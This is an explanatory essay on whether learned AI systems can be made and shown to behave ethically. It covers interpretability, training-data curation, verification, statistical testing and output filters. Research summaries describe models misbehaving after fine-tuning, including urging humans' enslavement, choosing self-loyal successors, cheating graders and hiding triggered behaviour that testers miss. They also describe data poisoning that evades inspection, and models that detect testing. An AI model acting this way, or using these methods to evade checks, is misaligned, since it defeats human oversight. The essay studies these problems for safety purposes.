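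In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, GPT-2 XL. thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the jump to 90% isn't a fair measure of progress, because both the model and the standard changed. For a closer comparison, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons from GPT-2 XL. He warns that any such figure depends on how much weak firing one counts and what one regards as "one thing".

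In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) later switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and the average penalty for its predictions rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge could predict with 95% accuracy whether it would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which is an easier test than telling apart passages on similar subjects. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do mix meanings.

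In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron adds the name "John" whether the subject is the fourth Gospel's author or the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. This neuron looks muddled if judged by its inputs, but it makes the same contribution each time. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons were related to the fact.

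Sceptics doubt that readable parts add up to a readable whole. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He also worries that a neuron with a harmless function could contribute to something sinister when it fires together with others. Errors in the descriptions of neurons also add up. If an answer depended on 100 neurons, and each description had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 100 were right would be only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An explanation can hold up despite a few wrong descriptions, but someone looking for a rare and dangerous exception can't assume that the errors are harmless.

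Open models also differ from the ones most people use. Cammarata says he found similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. But *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that outsiders can't tell whether the methods carry over to private models whose design is secret.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team no longer aims to fully understand a network's mechanisms and now concentrates on work that could help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, does this much better than earlier Claude models. A model's written reasoning is therefore becoming less informative, while its neurons are becoming easier to read.

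As of the end of 2026, researchers can often say what a part of a model responds to and can sometimes trace a particular output to its causes, but they have no description of a whole model comparable to MedEthEx's four lines. Opacity has become a matter of degree. How it should affect decisions about using such systems is a separate question.

### What comes in with web text

The usual cautionary example of uncurated data is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it down. Some of the worst posts simply repeated what users had told Tay to say. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users. It had cleaned and filtered the public data it used to build Tay, but after the release anyone with a Twitter account could add to that data, so a few very active users could have a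 disproportionate influence.

Developers of later systems mostly stopped letting models learn directly from strangers in public, but they collected far more text and images than anyone could check. In 2020, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset for teaching programs to recognise objects, after an audit by Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found racist and sexist slurs among its labels. Its creators said that the pictures were too many and too small to check by eye. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory confirmed more than 1,000 links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a set of almost 6 billion captioned pictures that developers had used to train image generators.

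Filtering can do harm as well. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a collection of English web pages that Google had cleaned, partly by dropping every page that contained a word from a blocklist. The blocklist removed about 42% of the pages in African American English, but about 6% of those in the English typical of White Americans. Whoever compiled the list probably didn't intend this, but a model trained on C4 would still have learned from less writing in African American English, including writing about right and wrong.

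### Delphi and the crowd's judgement

Delphi was an attempt to give a web-trained model better moral examples. Liwei Jiang and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, released it in October 2021. They took a language model trained on C4 and trained it further on about 1.7 million moral judgements, most of them made by paid crowd workers. Many of the situations judged came from advice columns and internet forums where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly.

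Delphi learned some subtle distinctions. Its answers were that killing a bear is wrong, that doing so to save your child is okay, and that doing so to please your child is wrong. Human raters accepted up to 92.1% of Delphi's answers, compared with 52.3% for OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, which had no special training for the task. But when Jiang and colleagues put Delphi online, people soon found that it gave an approving answer to genocide "if it makes everybody happy". It had probably learned that pleasant phrases tend to go with approval, as they do in most everyday cases. Guarini's network could have had the same kind of fault on a much smaller scale.

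Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to the whole project in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). Jiang and colleagues had described Delphi as a model of what people judge, yet it gave users moral verdicts by labelling things wrong or okay. Talat and colleagues argued that the average opinion of crowd workers doesn't establish what is right, and that a one-sentence description leaves out most of what a moral judgement depends on.

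The objection about averages would apply even if Delphi had predicted its crowd perfectly. Suppose 70 of 100 workers think it rude to refuse a relative's food, and the other 30 come from families where nobody minds. The "right" answer would be that refusing is rude, and the 30 would count as mistaken. When the data are carefully collected, the concern becomes whom the researchers hired rather than what happened to be on the web.

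Jiang and colleagues conceded part of this in the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, where they presented Delphi as predicting the judgements of US participants and wrote that it has limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. They also tested a hybrid in which written moral constraints help to correct the learned judgements. Allen, Smit and Wallach had described this combination of top-down and bottom-up design twenty years earlier.

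### Narrow training that spoils general behaviour

Delphi's examples were about ethics, but examples about other subjects can also change how a model behaves in general, as Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o and an open Qwen model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. The examples didn't warn the user about the holes, and they contained no hatred, threats or opinions.

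After fine-tuning on insecure code, the models also behaved badly on unrelated subjects. When one researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, the model replied that AIs are superior to humans and should enslave them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). On a set of selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the user's request to give a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That model stayed well behaved. The code alone therefore can't have caused the bad behavior, which seems to have depended on what the examples implied about whoever was answering.

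Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car repairs and other subjects. A model trained to give bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice, and it is harder to catch by reading the examples. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that the model had already learned this persona in pretraining and that the narrow fine-tuning strengthened it.

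This explanation connects the narrow examples to the uncurated text, and later work partly supports it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Afterwards, 17% to 35% of the models' answers to the test questions were misaligned. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the same features, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful machines. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict, to some extent, which questions it would later answer badly.

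But when Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on those web documents, the models did not reliably start behaving badly. Question-and-answer pairs that another language model had written from the same material did have an effect. Wang and colleagues had also found that human-written data had a much weaker effect. Models may learn the bad persona from web text, but so far the reliable way to bring it out is to train them on machine-written examples. This is only mildly reassuring, because developers now use a great deal of machine-written text.

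The damage can be easy to undo once someone notices it. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples, and harmless examples on an unrelated subject also worked.

### Removing text and adding it

If a model learns bad behavior from stories about villains, one remedy is to remove those stories before pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For one model, they used a blocklist to remove text about AI, including science fiction with evil machines, and replaced it with other text. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. For other models, they kept all the original text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and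 acts either well or badly.

They then gave each model scenarios with two options. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' specification or to the model's own values. The figures show how often each model chose the misaligned option before any fine-tuning:

| Pretraining text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Scenarios the added documents didn't cover |
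|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the unfiltered model showed little preference either way. Removing text helped, and adding good examples helped far more. The drop to 9% might partly reflect practice, because there were about 2,800 added documents for each question of that kind. But the drop to 6% on the other questions suggests that the model learned something more general.

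All the models then received the same further training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the unfiltered one. Oddly, the model with extra bad examples now also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen plenty of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. If so, the cleanest data won't always produce the best-behaved model. However, these were multiple-choice tests of small models, and a model that picks the right option may still act differently when carrying out a task.

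### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that harmless data can strengthen the effect of harmful data, although most people would expect it to dilute that effect. They told one copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and it kept answering in English, whoever was asking.

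Next they mixed the same 5,000 "poisoned" lists with 100,000 clean lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A model trained on this mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Training for just as long on only the 5,000 poisoned lists had no effect, so the extra training alone didn't explain the result. Without the clean lists, even twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4% of the time.

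The reason may be familiar to anyone with a food allergy. A person who has fallen ill after every peanut curry may blame curry. Eating many curries without peanuts, and staying well, points to the peanuts. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a list of numbers) always appears together with the name Michael, so nothing shows which of them goes with German. The clean lists have the task without the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for L, the share of the trait that the model shows when the name appears:

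L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n꜀ is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the name, respectively. Clarke and colleagues set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to about 0.015 and raises L to about 76%. If the clean examples are about something quite different, q is 0 and L stays at about 3%.

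The formula fits the overall pattern, but Clarke and colleagues consider it only a hypothesis. It can't explain, for instance, why another model, Gemma, learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists and no clean ones.

Speaking German to Michael is harmless, but they found the same effect with misbehaviour. They trained a model on examples of cheating on small tasks to satisfy the grader, under an instruction that openly asks for this. Developers sometimes add such an instruction hoping that the model will associate the cheating with it and behave normally without it. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When the cheating examples were only a fifth of the data and the rest were normal answers to similar tasks, the figure rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction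 it stayed at 4.5%, so a tester who used only ordinary instructions would have missed the increase.

Clarke and colleagues made their own poisoned data and used small models, so nobody knows how often this happens by accident in large models. But the effect also appeared in a tiny program that reads handwritten digits, which suggests that it isn't limited to language models.

### Would careful selection solve the problem?

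Selecting the training data clearly helps. A security expert who read Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples would have rejected them, and Tice and colleagues got better models by changing what they trained on. If developers could have a sensible person check every sentence, they would remove much of what the audits found.

Even so, such a person would need to know more than each sentence shows. The insecure code was harmful only when the user hadn't asked for it. The number lists look innocent even on close reading, and whether 5,000 of them have any effect depends on the other 100,000. An inspector who trained a test model on the suspicious batch alone would have approved it. The inspector would need to check the whole mixture together with the model that will learn from it, which amounts to training the model and seeing what happens. Selecting data also can't settle whose judgements to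 include, which was Delphi's difficulty, or guarantee that a network learns the intended lesson from good cases, which was Guarini's.

Opacity makes all of this harder. If someone had added a bad case to MedEthEx's training set, the principle would have changed and a reader could have spotted the change. With an opaque model, people have to catch the problem in the data or in the model's behaviour, though interpretability research is beginning to let them find it inside the model. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature sometimes signalled misalignment before their tests of the model's answers did. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons help an auditor find behaviour hidden in fine-tuned models, though for detecting harmful text they usually do worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

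Another idea is to have the model check itself. Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, repeated the insecure-code training on a small model, but had a copy of the model review its answers for ethics so that training could push it away from the bad ones. Its average alignment score was 91 out of 100, against 85 without the review. The review question was a version of Asimov's three laws, and replacing them with "what would Jesus do?" made almost no difference. This suggests that the improvement depended little on the wording of the principle and mostly on what the model had already learned about ethics from its training text. When Kolář tried the method on a model with a hidden bad behaviour that only a trigger brings out, the review detected nothing wrong until the trigger appeared.

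## Can ethical behaviour still be guaranteed in a learned system?

Kolář's model showed no sign of its hidden behaviour until the trigger appeared. A guarantee should cover such cases. For the rule-based machines it did, because the guarantee was a proof about every case within the stated assumptions. With learned systems, people also use "guarantee" to mean a *statistical bound*, which is a limit on how often the system is likely to fail, or an *outer check*, which is a separate program that blocks certain acts whatever the learned system proposes.

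Suppose a language model now runs the reminder robot, and its maker guarantees that it will never tell a resident to take more than the prescribed dose. That guarantee could rest on a proof that no conversation can lead to such advice, on a test of 10,000 conversations that produced none, or on a small program between the model and the loudspeaker that checks every dose against the prescription. A proof would give the strongest assurance, but nobody yet knows how to produce one for a model of this size.

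### What Rice's theorem rules out

A 1936 result in logic seems to rule out any proof that a learned system will behave ethically. Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would run for ever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and stop if the checker predicted that it would run for ever, so either prediction would be wrong.

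In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, proving that no general method can decide which programs have it. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will ever recommend a fatal dose. To find out whether a program P stops, someone could write a new program that runs P silently and then recommends a fatal dose. The new program makes the recommendation only if P stops, so the checker would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

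*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a moral dilemma in which a robot must decide whether to free a villain who says she has repented and has delivered new control software for a railway switch. She should stay in custody if the software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and go free otherwise. The robot can read all the code, nothing happens by chance, and one of the two choices is clearly right. Yet no algorithm can find the right choice for every piece of software she might deliver.

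Even if she promises that the software always responds quickly and never loops, the robot has the same problem, because it has to consider input signals of every length. The software could run some other program for more steps when the signal is longer, and misdirect a train only if that program stops. To know whether a dangerous signal exists, the robot would again have to solve Turing's problem.

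Englert and his co-authors used their theorem to challenge claims that armed robots would be morally superior to soldiers. They also worried that a government might use it to excuse a war crime as an unfortunate but provably unavoidable exception. They admitted that the undecidable cases might be rare and contrived, and made no claim about whether a human guard would do better.

Englert and colleagues wanted regulators to require every producer to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. This advice is consistent with their impossibility theorem, which concerns a checker that has to give the right verdict on any software it receives. A regulator can instead reject anything that arrives without a proof. Some good software will fail to get approval, but no dangerous software will get through if the specification is right.

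*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) draws a much stronger conclusion from the halting problem, that artificial agents can't predict the outcome of their algorithms before running them. This overstates the result, which only rules out a method that works for all programs. People often predict the outcome of particular programs, for example that a cash machine won't pay out more than its limit. A robot also doesn't need to predict whether its deliberation will end, because its designers can give it five minutes and have it call a nurse if it hasn't finished.

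*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people have already written a "judge function", a program that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, nobody can write a verifier that decides, for an arbitrary AI, whether all its outputs would satisfy the judge. But developers can instead build an AI from components with proven properties, combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. Melo and his colleagues therefore want alignment to come from a system's architecture, rather than have developers try to add or confirm it afterwards.

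They also point out that an ordinary neural network, unlike an arbitrary program, always stops after a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear steps. If its input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and in principle a computer could try them all. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, but the number of inputs makes it impractical. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white pictures of 10 × 10 pixels, and checking them at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of a hundred words.

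### Proving something about a small network

Verification researchers avoid trying inputs one at a time by calculating with whole ranges. A tiny invented network for the reminder robot shows how. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1, the danger of missing the dose (d) and how late the dose is (t), and it calls the nurse if its score is above 0.5:

- a = max(0, 2d + t − 1)
- b = max(0, t − d)
- score = a − b

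Suppose the weights came from training, and the maker wants to prove that the robot calls the nurse whenever d is at least 0.8 and t is at least 0.5. For those inputs, a is at least 2 × 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.1, and b is at most 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The score is therefore at least 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, so the robot always calls. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, and nobody needs to understand why training produced these weights.

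The method is cautious. It gives a minimum score of 0.9, but the true minimum is 1.1, because a and b can't both take their worst values at once. If the threshold were 1.0, the calculation would fail to prove that the score always stays above it, even though it does. Splitting the range of t fixes this. When t is between 0.5 and 0.8, b is 0 and the score is at least 1.1. When t is between 0.8 and 1, a is at least 1.4 and the score is at least 1.2. Both minimums are above 1.0, which completes the proof.

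A large network may need an enormous number of such splits. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that verifying networks of this type is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Memory is another limit, because the standard tools keep the network and their own calculations on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin reduced peak memory by 34–39% on some wide networks by storing the weights across two processors.

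The field holds a competition every year, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest results. Each task gives the tools a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool can either prove the property or refute it with a counterexample. Four of the benchmarks show the range:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
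|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | Advice stays within set limits over ranges of positions and speeds | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | 4,000 | Same label throughout a region around a sentence's paraphrases | 418 proved, 662 refuted |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label if every pixel changes by at most 1/255 | Overall winner proved 123 of 200 |
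| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label if certain pixels change slightly | Overall winner proved all 18 |

Some proofs about the aircraft networks once took days, but the best tools now settle all 186 tasks within about two minutes each. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers were harder to verify than VGGNet16, even though they are roughly 2,000 times smaller. Transformers combine more kinds of non-linear step, and the language models behind chatbots are also transformers.

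Trusting the proofs also requires trusting the programs that produce them. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, but the organisers penalised it ten times on other benchmarks for wrong or unsupported answers. The tool in second place, Vibecheck, received no penalties, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require proofs that others can check.

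The sentence classifiers come closest to ethics. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, a question that chatbots in the European Union must answer honestly. The other deals with medical queries. To create a property, the benchmark's designers took a sentence, generated paraphrases with the same meaning, and had a language model turn each paraphrase into a point described by 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing all these points. The property holds if the classifier gives the right label everywhere inside the box.

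A proof therefore covers infinitely many points in the box, but a user may word the question in a way that falls outside it. A refutation may also rest on a point in the box that matches no real sentence. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, which is much larger than the classifier.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes checks on whether a complete language model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, makes stable next-word predictions when the numbers representing the text change very slightly. These changes are much smaller than those needed to replace one word with another. Even so, the certificates from these checks depend on a safety factor chosen by testing. Raising it from 1.5 to 2 removed the wrong certificates in the test set, but reduced the share of certified cases at one setting from 54% to 40%. Some current models have trillions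 of parameters, thousands of times as many as GPT-2.

### Why "ethical" is hard to specify

Even if computers became fast enough to verify the largest models, someone would still have to write down what to verify. Formal methods require us to define correctness in exact mathematical terms, and, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) puts it, "if we could, we probably would not need a neural network anymore." Developers train a network to recognise cats because nobody can write the rule for what a cat looks like. The competition avoids this problem by checking only whether a label stays the same when the picture barely changes, which doesn't require a definition of a cat.

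Ethical concepts have the same problem, and they also depend on circumstances. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), co-written by several builders of the verified machines, argues that general ethical guidelines are very abstract, and that programmers can implement one only by choosing a single clear interpretation. No programmer can consider every interpretation that different situations might call for.

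One norm is that the robot shouldn't deceive residents. Suppose a woman with dementia asks when her husband, who died nine years ago, is coming home. The robot could tell her the truth, say that he'll be back later, or ask her to talk about him. Experienced carers disagree about which answer is best, and it may depend on whether she asked the same thing this morning and how she took the answer. A specification would have to state which sentences count as deception after which conversations. If it only prohibited false statements, the robot could comply by saying "He isn't here at the moment", which is true but probably misleading.

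In 2017, Charisi and colleagues discussed the "Cake or Death" problem, in which an agent is unsure whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a cake. Any philosopher would find this easy, but Charisi and colleagues observed that a machine has no common sense unless somebody programs it in. Today's language models have learned a great deal of common sense from text, and any of them will choose the cake. But they learned it without anyone specifying it, so there is still no exact statement of it to verify them against.

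Developers could instead train a second model to recognise deception and use its classifications as the specification. They might then try to prove that the robot never says anything the second model would mark as deceptive. But if the second model misses polite evasions, the robot could use them and still meet the specification. The proof would show only that one opaque system meets a standard set by another, and people would still need some other reason to trust the second model.

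### The Guaranteed Safe AI programme

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, sets out the best-known plan for extending proofs to advanced AI. In this plan, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate can be a proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

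This plan doesn't require anyone to understand the AI or verify all its parameters. Suppose an opaque network proposes insulin doses for a diabetic patient. The world model describes how insulin, meals and exercise change her blood sugar, and the specification states that her blood sugar must not fall below a certain level. The network can compute a dose by any method, but the pump delivers it only if the verifier can prove that the dose meets the specification. If it can't do so in time, the pump uses a cautious standard dose. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to help build the world models and find the proofs, since both would be too much work for people alone.

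Andrew Dickson criticised such plans in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model behind it is accurate. For example, no model of the human body is accurate enough to support strong guarantees about what a new molecule will do to it. The insulin pump has a smaller version of this problem. If the model assumes that the patient digested her breakfast when she vomited it, the dose is dangerous even though the certificate is valid.

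Engineers already certify bridges and aircraft using imperfect models, with margins for what they don't know. This is a good defence of the plan when it is applied to insulin pumps, power grids and other systems that people can describe in numbers, but it is much less convincing for a general assistant, whose effects depend on what people do after reading its answers. A world model for such an assistant would have to predict how people behave, and the specification would have to define harm in every area of life.

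Since 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded the plan through a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, set up with Dalrymple as its director. There has also been some technical progress. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models exact specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny and 27% of those in Lean, and models have improved a great deal since then. Vibecheck is another sign that AI can now do much of the work of building verifiers. But these advances help mainly with the verifier, and someone still has to supply the right specification.

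### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Without a proof, the maker can test the system and calculate how bad it could still be. Suppose the robot fails in a fraction p of conversations, and the maker tests n conversations that are independent of one another. The chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the maker sees no failures, it can ask how large p could be before such a clean result would be surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time. The limit is where

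(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, its maker can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 3/n is an upper bound, and the true rate may be much lower or even zero. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a run of n tests without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty.

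A bound that sounds small can still allow a lot of failures when many people use a system. After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, and in 10 million uses that would mean about 3,000 failures:

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |
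| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

To bound the expected number of failures in 10 million uses at one, the maker would need 30 million tests without a failure, three times the number of uses. If one of the 10,000 tests fails, the bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If testers write 100 situations and reword each of them 100 times, they have 10,000 tests, but the robot may handle all the versions of a situation in the same way. In the worst case, the maker learns only as much as from 100 tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%.

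It also assumes that the tests are like a random sample of later use, which is harder to ensure. The model that answered only Michael in German would pass any number of tests in which nobody was called Michael. Someone who wants the robot to misbehave won't pick a conversation at random, and if they find one that works, they may post it online for thousands of others to copy. Some models also detect when people are testing them. When the model is updated, the maker strictly speaking has to start counting again, because the old tests were of a different system.

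The rule of three applies only when testing finds no failures, and testers often do find failures in current models. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 30 of 1,000 test scenarios, or 3%. If the testers deliberately made the rule easier to break than usual, the rate in ordinary jobs may differ. The test result is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but it doesn't guarantee how a model will behave in ordinary use.

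### Putting a check around the model

Today, the only way to prove anything about how a large learned system behaves is to check its outputs from outside. In the method from Melo and colleagues, a judge function examines each output the model produces. The system releases the output if it passes and otherwise substitutes a default that the judge is known to accept. Every output that leaves the system therefore satisfies the judge, even if the model is malicious and nobody can read any of its parameters.

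The ethical governor for armed robots worked on the same principle and had the same needs, above all a safe default and no way to bypass the check. The proof is easy because all the difficulty lies in defining the judge, which Melo and his co-authors acknowledge is the main obstacle in practice.

For some harms, an exact definition is possible because the act itself settles the matter. A filter can compare a dose with a prescription or a payment with a list of approved accounts. For others, the same words or actions may be fine in one setting and terrible in another. "How many of these tablets would be dangerous?" is a sensible question from a new carer, and an alarming one from a resident who has been saying that she wants to die. If the robot tells a daughter about her mother's illness, whether it has done wrong depends on what the mother agreed to. Most real harms are partly definable:

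| Harm | What a filter can check | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose | Today's total is within the prescription | Pills she keeps in a drawer |
| Theft | Payments go only to approved accounts | A swindler who persuades her to approve his |
| Loss of privacy | No recording leaves the flat | The robot telling a visitor what the doctor said |
| Manipulation | The answer contains no phrase from a banned list | Nearly all manipulation |

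The checks in the middle column are worth having. A maker can prevent the robot from uploading video without first settling what respect for privacy means. But proof that all four checks always work would show only that the robot follows four rules, and it could still be a cruel companion.

Agents cause another problem because they act in many steps. If the filter limits each payment to £100, the robot can still make ten payments of £90, which together cost the resident £900. Melo and his co-authors warn that a guarantee about single outputs may not hold when developers put a model in a loop, where it reads the results of its actions and continues. The loop might also never end. They recommend a limit on the number of steps, which is easy to enforce. To stop the payments, however, the filter also has to keep a running total.

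Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, offers a language for rules of this kind. A designer can specify a condition that must hold for some period after certain events, and what the agent should do if it doesn't. For example, after the robot makes a payment, its total for the next 24 hours must stay under £100, or the robot must stop paying and call the family. Costantini argues that proofs done before deployment aren't enough for agents that keep learning, because their later knowledge and goals may differ from those the proofs covered. Tests in advance can't cover every critical situation either.

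These checks have limits. The designer can have a condition checked only at intervals, and a check that runs every five minutes can detect a payment only after it has been made. Costantini would let agents modify themselves, and sometimes let learned rules override their designers' rules. This could help when a designer's rule turns out to be foolish, but the agent is then no longer guaranteed to follow it. Costantini also quotes the view that specifying what to monitor is the biggest bottleneck in using such checks.

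Since nobody can write an exact rule against manipulation, developers train filters to recognise it from examples. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block harmful requests and answers, are filters of this type. A trained filter can use context that a list of phrases would miss, but it also makes mistakes, so the maker must again count failures. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 manipulative remarks in a million conversations, and the filter catches 99% of the manipulative remarks in a test set. At that rate, 10 would get through, but the real number could be much higher, because the remarks that the robot's own training failed to prevent may be subtle enough for a similar filter to miss too.

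One hope behind the sentence-classifier benchmark is that small trained networks, formally verified, could screen what reaches a larger model. Such a network could, for example, detect every question about whether the user is talking to a machine and trigger a fixed, honest answer. For now, the best tools can prove the right label for only 418 of the benchmark's 1,080 regions, and the proofs don't cover other ways of phrasing the question.

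## Can tests of behaviour show that an opaque system acts ethically?

A maker can use the rule of three to work out how many clean tests it needs, but only if the testers can recognise a failure. An overdose is easy to recognise, but people may disagree about whether the robot has failed when it tells a grieving woman a comforting half-truth. Researchers have proposed several ways to decide whether a machine's behaviour counts as ethical, and the oldest date from a time when ethical machines were small programs that anyone could read.

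### Moral Turing Tests

In 1950 Turing proposed a test in which judges put written questions to a computer and a person. The computer passes if the judges can't tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted the test to morality in 2000. In their first version, the judges question both about morality. Since someone can talk well about honesty and still lie, in a second version the judges read descriptions of what the person and the machine did.

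In either version, a machine can fail by behaving better than people do. If a care robot never loses patience with a rude resident, the judges will pick it out. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore also proposed a comparative test, in which judges see pairs of actions, one by a person and one by the machine, and say which is less moral. The machine passes if its actions come off at least as well as the person's. They worried that this standard is too low, because people often behave badly and will probably tolerate less harm from a machine than from another person. Counting pairs also ignores how bad each action is. A robot could do better than the person in 95 pairs out of 100 by being polite and patient, but leave someone on the floor with a broken hip in the other five.

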